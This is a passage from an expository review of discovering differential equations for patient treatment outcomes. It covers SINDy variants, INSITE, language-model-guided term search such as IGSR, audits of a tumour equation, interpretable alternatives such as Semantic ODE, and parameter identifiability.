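Weak-form methods avoid estimating rates. In the drug example, the level fell by 4.51 over the two days. If dx/dt = −kx, that fall must equal k times the area under the curve of the drug level. Joining the three measurements with straight lines gives an area of 15.16, so k is 4.51/15.16, or 0.298. This is almost the right answer, whereas estimating rates from the same measurements gave 0.26.

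*Weak SINDy* (2020) gives the general version. The modeller multiplies both sides of the ODE by a known curve φ (phi), called a test function, and adds up the result between times a and b:

φ(b)x(b) − φ(a)x(a) − ∫ φ′(t) x(t) dt = ∫ φ(t) F(x(t)) dt

F is the unknown right-hand side of the ODE, which the method builds from the library as before. The only slope left in the formula is φ′, the slope of the test function, which the modeller knows exactly. In the drug example, φ was 1 throughout, so its slope was zero. A real analysis uses many test functions covering different stretches of time, and each adds an equation to the regression.

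Adding up many measurements also averages out some of their noise. *Weak SINDy For Partial Differential Equations* (2020) extends the method to quantities that vary in space as well as time, and reports finding the correct terms in very noisy data without smoothing it first.

The weak form's drawback is that each total needs a reasonably long run of measurements. When Kacprzyk and colleagues compared methods on simulated patients, they could run the weak form on a simple drug model but not on tumours, because it doesn't support short, sparse records, which are common in hospitals.

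Both versions of SINDy also struggle with many variables. A library of all powers and products up to the third degree has 10 terms for two variables, but would have 3,276 for the 25 vital signs in the intensive-care tests of the previous section. Since SINDy only adds terms together, it can't use an expression such as one variable divided by another unless the modeller lists it.

Symbolic regression is more flexible. It assembles whole expressions from variables and operations, often by mutating and recombining the best ones so far, but the search can be much slower. Şahin, Kilbertus and Becker (2025), in *Predicting symbolic ODEs from multiple trajectories*, replaced the search with neural networks trained on tens of millions of invented systems. Each network takes up to four trajectories of a system and outputs an equation. As noise increased, SINDy and the symbolic-regression program PySR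 became less accurate, while the networks' accuracy held steady. Adding a second trajectory improved the networks' accuracy most, which makes sense because several equations can often fit a single trajectory. However, the test systems came from the same generator as the training systems and didn't involve treatments.

### One equation per treatment, one set of constants per patient

SINDy was designed for a single system, such as a swinging pendulum, but patients differ from one another and their treatments change. To account for these differences and changes, Kacprzyk and colleagues built INSITE (Individualized Nonlinear Sparse Identification Treatment Effect) on top of SINDy.

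INSITE first finds a separate population equation for each treatment option. If doctors can give or withhold chemotherapy and radiotherapy, there are four options and therefore four equations, and the model switches between them as a treatment plan proceeds. Doses can take any value, so the dose has to appear in the equation as a variable instead.

INSITE then keeps the form of each equation and adjusts its constants to the individual patient. It looks for the constants β⁽ⁱ⁾ (beta) for patient i that minimise this loss:

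L(β⁽ⁱ⁾) = (1/T⁽ⁱ⁾) ‖Y⁽ⁱ⁾ − Ŷ(X⁽ⁱ⁾, A⁽ⁱ⁾, β⁽ⁱ⁾)‖² + λ‖β̄ − β⁽ⁱ⁾‖²

The first part is the average squared difference between the patient's recorded outcomes, Y, and the outcomes the equation gives, Ŷ, for that patient's measurements, X, and treatments, A. T is the length of the record. The second part penalizes moving away from the population constants, β̄, and λ (lambda) sets the size of the penalty.

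INSITE penalizes a patient's constant for differing from the population's, which protects against reading too much into a few measurements. Suppose the population constant for clearing the drug is 0.3 per day. A new patient's drug level falls from 10 to 6.07 in a day, which on its own implies a constant of 0.5. With no penalty, INSITE would use 0.5. With a penalty weight of λ = 10, the value Kacprzyk and colleagues chose, the loss is lowest at about 0.46. With λ = 500, it is lowest at 0.32, so the patient's own measurement has little effect.

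INSITE can adjust an equation to a patient only if that patient has already received the treatment the equation describes. For a patient who has never had radiotherapy, the radiotherapy equation keeps its population constants. A doctor deciding whether to start radiotherapy would therefore get a forecast based partly on other people's average sensitivity to radiation.

To make a forecast, the computer starts from the latest measurement and solves the equation forward in small time steps, applying each planned treatment at its scheduled time. G-Net works similarly, but INSITE computes one future instead of averaging many. If the equation is correct and includes everything that matters, it needs neither weights nor balancing to handle confounders that change over time. But when chance plays a large part in a disease, a single future can differ from the average.

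### How accurate INSITE was

Kacprzyk and colleagues trained INSITE and the four networks published from 2018 to 2022 on 1,000 simulated patients with mild confounding (γ = 2), then used them to predict outcomes under counterfactual treatments. Errors here are percentages of the largest outcome in each simulator.

In the simple drug model, the drug leaves the body at a rate that depends on the treatment option, a recorded patient characteristic and some random variation between patients. Six steps ahead, INSITE's error was 0.05. The best network, G-Net, had an error of 0.97. To find out where the advantage came from, the researchers removed INSITE's two additions to SINDy separately and together:

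| | Constants refitted for each patient | Population constants only |
|---|---|---|
| Separate equation for each treatment | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| One equation for all treatments | 0.43 | 0.87 |

Giving each treatment its own equation helped most. The simulator itself uses one rule per treatment, and INSITE's library contained every term in the true equation. The networks also kept settings that earlier researchers had tuned for the tumour simulator. The twentyfold gap therefore reflects the benefit of knowing the true equation's structure and possible terms more than any general advantage of equations.

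That knowledge also reduces the amount of data needed. INSITE's error was 0.05 with records from only 10 patients, while the Causal Transformer's was 2.48 with 10 patients and 0.51 with 10,000.

Heavy measurement noise, with a standard deviation of 1, removed INSITE's advantage. Its error rose to 2.18, compared with 2.20 for the Causal Transformer. Outcomes in this model go up to 50, so noise of that size would produce an error of about 2 even for a perfect forecast. The population equations did slightly better without refitting, at 2.07, presumably because refitting adapted the constants to the noise in each patient's record.

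The standard cancer simulator, based on Geng and colleagues' equation, is a harder test because INSITE's library lacked the necessary terms. CRN was the best network at every horizon except the one-step horizon, where G-Net was slightly better at 0.59.

| Steps ahead | INSITE | CRN |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| 6 | 0.79 | 0.92 |

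CRN was more accurate for the first three steps and INSITE's equation for the next three. CRN's error grew with every step, while INSITE's stayed almost the same. The ranking therefore depends on how many steps ahead the models predict.

INSITE's lead at six steps depended on both refitting the constants and using a penalty. The population equations alone had an error of 1.23, no better than any of the four networks, and INSITE without a penalty had an error of 1.22. A penalty of λ = 500 would have reduced the error to 0.67, but it made INSITE less accurate on four other versions of the tumour simulator.

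These percentages are fractions of the largest tumour volume in the simulator, 1,150 cubic centimetres, so an error of 0.79% is about 9 cubic centimetres, more than the average tumour volume of 6.9. Half the recorded volumes are below 0.02 cubic centimetres. A few very large tumours therefore account for most of the error, and the comparison is a poor measure of how well either model predicts small ones.

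An ODE should also handle irregular visits well, since it gives a rate of change at every moment. Kacprzyk and colleagues tested this by deleting 10% of the measurements at random. However, all 18 average errors they report for it are identical to those from a different test with complete records, so it's unclear whether they come from a separate run. Random deletion is also an easier test than real hospital data, where sicker patients are measured more often.

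### When the right term isn't on the list

The growth term of the tumour equation, ρ log(K/x) × x, expands into one part proportional to x and another proportional to x log x. INSITE's library contained only the terms 1, x₀, x₁ and x₀x₁, where x₀ is the outcome and x₁ is a second variable. No weighted sum of these terms equals x log x, so the model was misspecified.

Kacprzyk and colleagues repeated the six-step tests with shorter and longer libraries:

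| Library | Simple drug model | Standard cancer simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Constant only | 28.33 | 17.36 |
| Constant, x₀, x₁ | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| The same plus x₀x₁ | 0.05 | 0.79 |
| The same plus squares | 0.04 | 1.29 |
| The same plus all cubic terms | 0.04 | 1.00 |

In the drug model, the true equation multiplies the amount of drug by a patient characteristic, and the error falls tenfold once the library includes that product. Adding unnecessary terms afterwards does no harm.

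The cancer results are less reassuring, because both of the longer libraries made INSITE less accurate than CRN, whose error was 0.92. Kacprzyk and colleagues recommend polynomial libraries as a robust approximation when the true terms are unknown, citing a theorem that polynomials with enough terms can match any continuous function on a closed interval as closely as one likes. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that regression will find a good polynomial in a limited set of records, or that the polynomial's predictions will stay sensible over six steps.

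Results also differed between versions of the tumour simulator, and a longer library was not always the safer choice. In one version, where chemotherapy entered the equation as a continuous drug concentration, the library without products had the lowest error, at 0.61 compared with 0.87 for the standard library.

Even experts can get the list wrong. Kacprzyk and colleagues give a library that they say would be correct for the tumour equation, but it contains log x and not x log x. SINDy can't multiply library terms together, so even this longer list would leave the model misspecified.

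### Trading overlap for the right equation

A correct equation can make up for some missing overlap, which Kacprzyk and colleagues describe as an exchange of assumptions. The modeller assumes, instead of overlap, that an ODE governs the disease, that each combination of starting condition and treatment plan leads to exactly one future, and that the library can express the ODE.

Suppose doctors have only prescribed doses between 0 and 2, and the outcome at dose a in that range is 10 − 2a. The outcome is 10 without the drug and 6 at dose 2. If the straight line is the true relationship, we can extend it to dose 4 and predict an outcome of 2, although no patient has received that dose.

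But suppose the drug's effect levels off at dose 2, as happens when a drug has occupied all the receptors it acts on. The outcome at dose 4 is then 6. Both curves fit every existing record perfectly, and any number of additional patients at doses between 0 and 2 wouldn't distinguish them. A few patients at dose 3 would, because the line predicts 4 and the levelling curve predicts 6. Without such patients, researchers have to choose between the curves using what they know about the drug's pharmacology.

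Assuming a form for the equation is worthwhile when knowledge of the mechanism is better than the coverage of the data. This is common in drug dosing, where researchers have studied absorption and clearance for decades, but less common in complicated illnesses such as sepsis.

Kacprzyk and colleagues tested the idea by raising γ in the standard cancer simulator, so that treatment depended more on tumour size. They report that INSITE's six-step error stayed low even under strong confounding. This is encouraging, particularly as INSITE's equation was only an approximation, but it isn't a clean test of the exchange, which requires the correct equation. The result also comes from one simulator, whose tumours follow the same smooth law whatever treatment they receive.

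INSITE still needs some overlap because it fits a separate equation to each treatment option. If no patient received chemotherapy and radiotherapy together, there would be no data from which to find the equation for that combination.

### Hidden confounders remain

Finding an equation does nothing to remove unmeasured confounding. Imagine that some tumours grow by 5% a day and others by 1%. Doctors can tell them apart from something they see on the scans but don't record. They give a drug to every patient with a fast-growing tumour and to nobody else. The drug reduces growth by 2 percentage points, so treated tumours grow by 3% a day and untreated ones by 1%. ODE discovery would return:

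dx/dt = 0.03x with the drug, and dx/dt = 0.01x without it

These equations are short and readable, and they fit the data perfectly. But they imply that the drug triples the growth rate, when it actually slows growth.

Refitting the constants doesn't remove the bias here. A treated patient's tumour grows by 3%, as the equation for treatment already predicts, and INSITE leaves the equation for no treatment at 1% because the patient has never gone without the drug. If patients went on and off the drug, refitting could recover the drug's true effect, because the same patient's tumour would grow by 5% off the drug and 3% on it. But that works only if the tumour's underlying growth rate stays constant. If doctors start the drug when something unrecorded gets worse, the bias comes back.

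Kacprzyk and colleagues' method assumes that the data include every variable in the equation for every patient. They compare this assumption to the usual ones of consistency and no unmeasured confounding, and say it is arguably even stricter.

### Letting a language model propose the terms

An equation is only as good as the library of candidate terms it is built from. One way to improve the library is to have a large language model write it. These models are trained on many textbooks and papers, including ones on pharmacology, and can suggest terms that a modeller might not think of.

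In drug development, specialists find such equations by hand. They propose a model of how a drug moves through the body, fit it to measured concentrations, study the errors and try again. The conference abstract *Large language model guided discovery of population pharmacokinetic structural models* describes this process as slow and reports that earlier attempts to automate it optimised a single number over a fixed set of models.

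*Data-Driven Discovery of Dynamical Systems in Pharmacology using Large Language Models* (Holt, Qian and colleagues, 2024) introduced D3, an early system of this kind, in which several language-model agents propose and revise equations. The agents receive feedback on whether their code failed and how large the overall error was. *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (Saveliev, Holt and colleagues, 2026) argues that this feedback is too coarse, because a single error score doesn't show which part of an equation is wrong.

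Their alternative, IGSR, which they released in May 2026, scores each term separately. The language model reads a description of the problem and suggests about five terms at a time. Ordinary regression gives each term a weight. The program then sets one weight to zero, leaves the others unchanged, and measures how much the squared error rises on records that it held back from the fitting:

Δⱼ = error without term j − error with all terms

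If the error is 0.02 with every term and 0.50 without the radiotherapy term, that term's influence is 0.48. The program keeps the six terms with the most influence and gives the language model a list of the terms it kept and dropped. It uses Monte Carlo tree search to explore several revisions of each equation, returning most often to the promising ones.

Saveliev and colleagues tested IGSR, using GPT-4o as the language model, on simulated lung tumours treated with chemotherapy and radiotherapy. Over 25 runs, its mean squared error was 0.014, close to a recurrent neural network's 0.013 and far below the 0.399 of PySR, the next-best equation-finding method. On real data about how quickly patients clear the blood thinner warfarin, IGSR's error was 0.565, slightly worse than the 0.497 of ICSR, another language-model method, but better than the recurrent network's 0.756.

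IGSR's method of choosing terms and its tree search both seem to matter. On the same tumour data, its normalised error was 0.0008. The error rose to 0.29 when a language model used only the overall error to choose which terms to keep, to 0.63 without the tree search, and to 4.85 with both changes. Results varied widely between runs when only one change was made, so it's hard to say which part matters more.

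Saveliev and colleagues knew the true tumour equation, so they could check which of its terms IGSR found. It found the terms for drug clearance and for cell death from radiotherapy in all 25 runs, and the term for cell death from chemotherapy in 24. It found the growth term x log x in only 12 runs, which recovered six of the seven true terms. The other 13 runs approximated the growth curve with combinations of √x and log x, and were less accurate.

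No run found the seventh term, which makes cell death depend on the square of the radiation dose, d. The researchers call its contribution negligible, but with their constants it accounts for about a sixth of the cells killed by a dose of 2 gray. If every dose in the data is either 0 or 2 gray, no method could find this term, because d² always equals 2d and the linear term can absorb it. The resulting equation would be accurate at 2 gray but would understate cell death at 4 gray by about 14%, the same problem as with the levelling dose curve.

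Geng and colleagues published the tumour equation in 2017 and many machine-learning papers have reprinted it, so GPT-4o may have remembered some of its terms, which would make the test easier. To guard against this, Saveliev and colleagues also tested IGSR on 128 problems from a benchmark designed to prevent memorisation. IGSR had the best average rank for predictive accuracy among the seven methods compared on those problems, one of which was a variant of IGSR. Saveliev and colleagues acknowledge that IGSR is unlikely to find a term if nothing like it appears in the language model's training data or instructions.

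IGSR's scores measure how well a term predicts, not whether it causes anything. In the example of fast and slow tumours, a term for the drug would have high influence and the wrong sign. The surest way to test causation is an experiment, and Saveliev and colleagues ran one in a different field. IGSR produced an equation for how strongly the enzyme that copies genes into RNA pauses at certain points. The equation implied that DNA methylation, a chemical mark on genes, reduces pausing. The researchers treated human cancer cells with a drug that removes the mark, and pausing increased, as predicted.

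Other groups use the language model differently. *LLM-ODE* (2026) uses one to guide the mutations in an evolutionary search and tests this method on 91 dynamical systems with up to four variables. *LLM-Guided ODE Discovery and Parameter Inference from Small-Cohort Aggregate Data* (Yang, Karakioulaki and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for rare diseases, where there are few patients and privacy rules may prevent hospitals from sharing records.

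AgentODE works from summary statistics of the whole patient group, such as average trajectories and correlations between measurements. A language model, GPT-5.2, proposes an equation and a range of plausible values for each constant. The program uses these to simulate a population of patients and compares its statistics with the real ones. The language model then adjusts the ranges based on the differences, up to ten times for each equation.

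Yang and colleagues compared AgentODE with methods that had access to every patient's trajectory. The table gives the average prediction error. LLM-SR is another language-model method, which the researchers adapted to find ODEs. A neural ODE is a network that learns rates of change without producing a readable equation.

| Data | AgentODE (summaries only) | LLM-SR | Neural ODE |
|---|---|---|---|
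| Simulated drug and immune response | 0.064 | 0.015 | 0.685 |
| Acute kidney injury, 353 admissions | 2.56 | 2.58 | 6.16 |
| Rare skin disease, 46 patients | 0.644 | 0.532 | 0.528 |

AgentODE did well with so little information, but it had the highest error of the three methods on the skin disease. Yang and colleagues still prefer its equation because it agreed with a model that experts had developed independently, whereas they judged LLM-SR's equation medically implausible. They argue that the methods with lower errors had fitted the noise in 231 scattered measurements.

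They may well be right, because they calculated the skin-disease errors on the same patients they used to fit the models, and a model can lower that error by fitting noise. But agreement with experts is weaker evidence when a language model proposed the equation, because a language model trained on the medical literature will tend to suggest relationships that experts already believe in, whether or not the data from the 46 patients support them.

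## What can be checked in an equation that cannot be checked in a network?

A reader can work out from a short equation what it predicts for every tumour size and treatment plan, including those not found in any patient's records. With a network, a tester usually has to try one patient and one plan at a time. However, checking an equation only reveals behaviour that contradicts what people already know, so a false equation can pass every check.

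### An audit of the tumour equation

The tumour equation from the first section is:

dx/dt = (ρ log(K/x) − chemotherapy term − radiotherapy term) × x

Both treatment terms have a minus sign and positive constants, so more treatment always slows growth or speeds up shrinkage. Checking signs would catch the pair of equations in the previous section that made a helpful drug appear to triple a tumour's growth rate. It wouldn't catch confounding that only makes a drug look weaker than it is, because the sign would still be right.

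Rewriting the equation for the logarithm of volume gives a stronger result. If u(s) is the sum of the two treatment terms at time s, a treatment plan changes log x at time t by this amount, compared with no treatment:

−∫₀ᵗ e^(−ρ(t−s)) u(s) ds

The starting volume doesn't appear in the formula, so a given plan shrinks all tumours with the same ρ and sensitivity to treatment by the same fraction. This conclusion covers infinitely many tumours and plans, which no series of trial runs could do. The effect of each dose on log x fades at rate ρ. If ρ is 0.01 per day, half of the effect is gone after 69 days, and an oncologist can judge whether that is believable.

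Checking the units reveals a problem. The growth term is a rate per day, as it should be, because ρ is per day and log(K/x) has no units. But α is per gray, so the radiotherapy term αd + βd² has no units, when it should also be a rate per day. The equation works only if each dose acts over exactly one day. If a programmer switched to hourly steps, divided ρ by 24 and left the radiotherapy term alone, a dose of 2 gray would leave about one tumour cell in 10,000 alive after a day instead of two in three. In *Analysing the Structural Identifiability and Observability of Mechanistic Models of Tumour Growth*, González Vázquez and Villaverde (2025) make the units consistent by writing each dose as an instantaneous pulse.

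As x approaches zero, log(K/x) grows without limit, so the smaller a tumour gets, the faster it regrows relative to its size. Under a constant treatment term u, the tumour settles at K × e^(−u/ρ), which can be tiny but is never zero. The equation alone can't predict a cure, so Geng and colleagues need their separate rule that a tumour is under control once fewer than one cell survives. *Differences in predictions of ODE models of tumor growth* (Murphy, Jaafari and Dobrovolny, 2016) uses log(K/(x + c)) instead. The small constant c keeps the relative growth rate finite, so a strong enough treatment can eliminate the tumour.

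At the other extreme, an untreated tumour approaches K and stays there. If the fitted K were smaller than many recorded tumours, the equation would predict that those tumours shrink without treatment. Checking large sizes is even more useful for equations that a computer has found. Suppose a search returned dx/dt = 0.02x + 0.0001x². Solving this equation shows that a tumour of 100 cubic centimetres would reach infinite volume on day 55, even though its initial growth of 3 cubic centimetres a day looks harmless.

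Doubling the radiation dose from 2 to 4 gray raises the radiotherapy term from 0.38 to 0.90, using the median α that Geng and colleagues estimated. One dose of 4 gray kills 59% of the cells, while two doses of 2 gray kill 54%. If the d² term were missing, as it was from every equation IGSR found, the two schedules would kill the same percentage, and a radiation specialist would notice the error. The chemotherapy term also seems doubtful, because it is proportional to the drug concentration, whereas the effects of many drugs level off at high doses.

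### What a network can offer

Modellers can give four kinds of assurance about a network, and each answers a different question:

| Assurance | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Behavioural test | Does the network respond sensibly for these patients and plans? |
| Built-in constraint | Can the network ever break this rule? |
| Prediction interval | How far off is the network likely to be for patients like these? |
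| Warning about unfamiliar patients | Do the records contain similar patients who received a similar plan? |

In a behavioural test, the tester gives the network the same patient history twice, once with a planned dose of 2 gray and once with 4 gray, and checks that it doesn't predict a larger tumour for the larger dose. One failure proves a fault, but if 1,000 randomly chosen patients all pass, the tester can only be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of similar patients would fail. That bound doesn't apply to patients unlike those tested. *Beyond the ATE* (Piskorz, Kacprzyk and colleagues, 2025) argues that networks which predict outcomes from full patient histories are hard to validate because nobody can explore every combination of history and treatment plan.

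A constraint built into the network's structure can provide the same kind of guarantee as an equation. For example, a designer can restrict the signs of the parameters that connect dose to outcome, so that a larger dose always lowers the predicted tumour volume. Penalising violations during training is weaker, because it discourages them in the training records but does not rule them out elsewhere. Both methods require the designer to think of a correct rule in advance. A rule that a larger dose always improves predicted survival would be dangerous for a drug that becomes toxic at high doses.

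Conformal prediction puts an interval around each prediction of any model, whether an equation or a network. The modeller holds back some patients from training, say 99, predicts their outcomes and sorts the errors by size. If the 90th smallest error is 12 cubic centimetres, every new prediction gets an interval of 12 cubic centimetres on either side, so a less accurate network gets wider intervals. On average, the intervals will contain the outcomes of at least 90% of new patients, provided these patients come from the same population as the 99.

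The 90% is an average across all patients, so the intervals could contain nearly all outcomes for small tumours and only half of those for large ones. It is also specific to the treatments that doctors chose. For a plan that similar patients rarely receive, the modeller has to reweight the held-back patients by their treatment probabilities, which again requires overlap and no unmeasured confounding.

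Some networks produce a range of outcomes themselves. *Generative Modeling of Clinical Time Series via Latent Stochastic Differential Equations* (Aslanimoghanloo, ElGazzar and van Gerven, 2025) adds random disturbances to a network that learns rates of change. Running the network many times for one patient gives a spread of possible futures. The paper reports better accuracy and uncertainty estimates than two comparison networks, on simulated lung tumours and on records of 12,000 intensive-care patients. But such ranges lack the conformal guarantee and can be too narrow, as CausalLongPFN's were for simulated cancer.

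A program can warn about unfamiliar patients by measuring how far a patient is from the nearest training records, or by flagging patients for whom several separately trained networks give different predictions. It has to check the patient and the treatment plan together, because the training records may include many patients with large tumours but none whose large tumour was left untreated.

### When an equation is too long to read

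The audit worked because the tumour equation is short and its terms have meanings. A closed-form model may lack either property. *No Equations Needed* (Kacprzyk and van der Schaar, 2025) tested this with simulated blood levels of tacrolimus, a drug that stops transplant patients from rejecting their new organ. The paper used SINDy to fit equations of different lengths to the first 24 hours of data after a dose, then checked their predictions for the next 24. On the paper's scale, the drug level peaks between 0.6 and 1.3.

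| Model | Error, first 24 hours | Error, next 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Equation, 1 term | 0.222 | 0.024 |
| Equation, 2 terms | 0.112 | 0.054 |
| Equation, 5 terms | 0.101 | 16.9 |
| Equation, 10 terms | 0.029 | 18.7 |
| Equation, 15 terms | 0.020 | 77.6 |
| Semantic ODE | 0.016 | 0.033 |
| Semantic ODE, edited | 0.018 | 0.015 |

Readers can see what is wrong with the short equations from their terms. The one-term equation is dx/dt = −3.06xt, where x is the drug level and t is time, so the level can only fall. But patients swallow tacrolimus, and its level in the blood rises first. The equation does well on the second day only because it predicts almost no drug by then, which is about right. The two-term equation is dx/dt = 5.56 − 43.10xt. The constant 5.56 means that the drug enters the blood at the same rate forever after a single dose.

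The fifteen-term equation is closed-form and fits the first day well, but nobody could check it just by reading it. As with a network, a reader has to run it to predict its behaviour. It mixes sines, cosines and powers of time with multipliers in the millions. At time zero, with no drug in the blood, terms as large as 8.9 million cancel to leave a rate of about 16, but on the second day they no longer cancel.

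Equations can still be a good way to describe drug levels. The simulated data came from a closed-form model with six short equations, which track the drug from the gut through the blood to other tissues. SINDy was given only the blood level, one of the six quantities, and a general-purpose library that included sines and cosines. A pharmacologist would have written much better equations. Closed form helps a reader when the equation is short and its terms correspond to something in the body.

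### Reading the curve instead of the equation

People who audit an equation mostly want to know what its curves look like: whether the drug level peaks, when it peaks and where it ends up. Kacprzyk and van der Schaar therefore proposed predicting these features directly.

*Towards Transparent Time Series Forecasting* (Kacprzyk, Liu and van der Schaar, 2024) introduced TIMEVIEW, which predicts a whole curve from fixed patient characteristics and a dose. Its neural network can output only smooth curves made of cubic pieces, so a program can calculate exactly where each one rises, falls or bends. The user can move a slider for the dose and see where the predicted curve changes from tumour growth to shrinkage. On real tacrolimus data, TIMEVIEW's error was 0.31, compared with 0.29 for the best black boxes. However, it can't use a patient's earlier measurements.

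Semantic ODE, the newer system, doesn't need a neural network. For each starting drug level, it first picks a curve shape from a list. With the tacrolimus data, it always picked one that rises to a peak, falls faster and faster, then flattens out towards a limit. It then predicts the shape's landmarks, such as the time and height of the peak, the final level and the time taken to get halfway there. A separate routine draws a smooth curve through the landmarks. Each landmark depends only on the starting level, so a reader can see the whole model in a few graphs.

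The graphs showed that the final drug level was close to but not exactly zero, which is impossible for a drug that the body clears. The researchers set it to zero and retrained the model. The error on the second day fell from 0.033 to 0.015, while the error on the first day barely changed. This edit would be hard to make in the fifteen-term equation, where no single number controls the final level. The equivalent edit is easy in the tumour equation, because K is the final size.

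Semantic ODE's advantage was much smaller on real data. For tumour measurements from eight clinical trials, its error was 0.234, or 0.229 when the researchers specified that tumours shrink and then regrow. A neural ODE had an error of 0.228 and a five-term SINDy equation 0.243. These differences are about as large as the variation between runs.

The system also handles only one quantity at a time. It describes every curve with a limited number of pieces, so it can't predict an oscillation that continues indefinitely. This is a serious restriction in medicine, where daily dosing makes drug levels rise and fall for as long as treatment lasts. Kacprzyk and van der Schaar show a first extension to three quantities in a simulated epidemic, but they had to specify the shapes in advance.

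### Effects over dose and time

Semantic ODE predicts outcomes, but a doctor choosing a treatment also needs the difference between outcomes. Piskorz and colleagues point out that the difference between two readable models may not be readable. Suppose a symptom score t days after treatment is 10e^(−0.3t) with a drug and 10e^(−0.2t) without it. Both curves fall towards zero, but the gap between them, which is the drug's benefit, grows to about 1.5 points on day 4 and then shrinks. Neither curve alone shows this peak. With longer equations, the gap can be much harder to work out.

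Piskorz and colleagues therefore model the effect itself:

τₜ(a) = E[Yₜ(a) − Yₜ(0)]

SemanticATE, an adapted Semantic ODE, models the average effect of dose a at time t after treatment. Since no patient can be observed both with and without the drug, a first model is trained on untreated patients to predict how each treated patient would have fared without it. Subtracting this prediction from the patient's recorded outcome gives an estimated effect. SemanticATE is then fitted to these estimates, with the dose determining the curve's shape and landmarks. The final model is readable, but it depends on the first, which by default is a black box made of many decision trees.

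In one simulated test, the graphs showed the peak effect rising with dose up to about 0.6 on the dose scale, beyond which larger doses would add little. They also showed an effect at the moment of treatment, before the drug could have acted, and the researchers corrected this by hand. Together, the correction and a restriction on the curve's shape raised the average error from 0.04 to 0.08 in this test and hardly changed it in two others, so making a model more plausible doesn't always make it more accurate.

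On simulated tacrolimus data, SemanticATE's error was 0.41 within the period covered by the training data, compared with 0.27 for polynomial regression. Just beyond that period, SemanticATE's error was 0.04 and polynomial regression's was 211. The decision-tree model did well in both periods, with errors of 0.40 and 0.11. SemanticATE had the advantage of prior information that the effect eventually levels off.

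The method applies only to randomised trials in which the timing of measurements doesn't depend on patients' health. It estimates the average effects of a single treatment decision, so it can't identify which patients benefit or compare treatment plans that change over time. It also doesn't yet quantify the uncertainty in its estimates.

### Two equations that fit the same scans

Even a short equation with sensible behaviour can be wrong, because a different equation may fit the same data just as well. For example, an untreated tumour could be described by the Gompertz growth term from the tumour equation, with ρ = 0.01 and K = 1,000, or by logistic growth, dx/dt = 0.05x(1 − x/97), in which growth relative to size falls linearly as the tumour gets larger.

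| Day | Gompertz (cm³) | Logistic (cm³) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 10 | 15.5 | 15.5 |
| 20 | 23.0 | 23.1 |
| 30 | 33.0 | 33.0 |
| 60 | 80 | 68 |
| 100 | 184 | 92 |
| 200 | 536 | 97 |

Scans could not distinguish these tumours in the first 30 days, but by day 100 one is twice the size of the other. The early scans also cannot show whether a drug would cure the patient, because the tumours respond differently to treatment. If a drug adds a constant treatment term of 0.06 per day, the logistic tumour disappears, because its growth rate never exceeds 0.05. The Gompertz tumour shrinks to 2.5 cubic centimetres and stays there.

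Murphy and colleagues found this kind of disagreement in real data. They fitted seven growth equations to seven measurements of a tumour growing in mice over 65 days. All seven fitted reasonably well, then diverged after the last measurement. The Gompertz and logistic equations gave a maximum size of about 2,000 cubic millimetres, the Bertalanffy equation gave about 16,000, and the other four had no maximum. The Bertalanffy equation had the smallest error on these measurements, but a different equation best predicted the next seven. When they fitted the equations to all 14 measurements, the logistic equation fitted best.

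They also report a 12-fold spread in the time a tumour takes to double and a 6-fold spread in the chemotherapy needed to suppress it. Checking the units casts doubt on both figures. In the Bertalanffy equation, dV/dt = aV^(2/3) − bV, they use a − b as the initial growth rate, but a and b have different units, so the result would change if they measured tumours in cubic centimetres rather than cubic millimetres. By their own formula for long-run size, the dose they call curative would hold the tumour at 1 cubic millimetre. The Mendelsohn equation, the only other one that gives extreme values, has the same problem. The seven equations do disagree about treatment, but how much they disagree depends partly on the choice of unit.

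Equations that include treatment can be equally hard to tell apart. *Different ODE models of tumor growth can deliver similar results* (Koziol, Falls and Schnitzer, 2020) compared two ways of representing the delay before a cancer drug takes effect and found little difference in how well they fitted data from mice.

### One equation with many possible constants

An equation can have the right form and still have the wrong constants. Porthiyas, Nussey and colleagues (2024), in *Practical parameter identifiability and handling of censored data with Bayesian inference*, give the example of a tumour whose cells divide at rate a and die at rate b. Measurements of its size reveal only the difference, a − b. A tumour with division and death rates of 0.05 and 0.03 per day grows by 2% a day, and so does one with rates of 0.03 and 0.01. But a drug that halves cell division would make the first shrink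 by 0.5% a day, while the second would keep growing by 0.5% a day.

A constant is structurally identifiable if perfect measurements would determine it uniquely, and practically identifiable if the real, noisy measurements do. *A Systematic Computational Framework for Practical Identifiability Analysis in Mathematical Models* (2025) notes that practical identifiability still has no universally accepted mathematical definition. *Parameter uncertainty in dynamical models* (2026) proposes an index for it.

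A common check is to fix one constant at a series of values, refit the others each time, and see how much worse the fit becomes. If the fit hardly changes, the data can't determine that constant. Porthiyas and colleagues expect this to be usual for a tumour's maximum size when data are limited. In the mouse data they analysed, researchers had to put the animals down once tumours reached 1.5 cubic centimetres, long before the tumours would have stopped growing.

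González Vázquez and Villaverde checked 20 published tumour models for structural identifiability. All the growth models without treatment passed, although one with two types of tumour cell needed the right measurements. Both basic radiotherapy models, which use the same αd + βd² term as the tumour equation, failed, probably because the study treated radiation as a constant input, which makes it impossible to separate growth from cell death. Scans before treatment and doses of different sizes could separate them. The more realistic immunotherapy models did worse. In one model of engineered immune cells attacking a tumour, only 13 of 23 constants were identifiable.

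This weakens one of the main advantages of an equation. Comparing a patient's α with the published median means little if many values of α would fit that patient's scans equally well. The software may not reveal the problem. *A nonparametric approach to practical identifiability of nonlinear mixed effects models* (2025) examines the type of model drug developers commonly use, which combines population averages with differences between patients. With simulated white-blood-cell counts, the ten best fits all matched the data quite well, but their constants fell into three groups.

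Networks have the same problem on a larger scale. Campo-Manzanares and Balsa-Canto (2026), in *Identifiability-aware neural ordinary differential equations for parsimonious and reliable dynamic modelling*, compared two networks trained on a simulated oscillator. The network with 1,362 parameters had errors of 7–8% on the training data and 12–14% from a new starting point, compared with below 1% and about 4% for the network with 32 parameters. They could not calculate confidence intervals for the larger network's parameters. Its size may not be the only reason it did worse, because they trained the two networks differently and the larger one didn't fit even the training data well.

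A second test combined a known equation with a small network. The widest confidence interval for any parameter was 881% when all the data came from one starting point. Splitting the same amount of data between two starting points reduced it to 278%, and removing unnecessary parameters reduced it to 84%. Varied data can therefore help more than extra measurements of the same kind.

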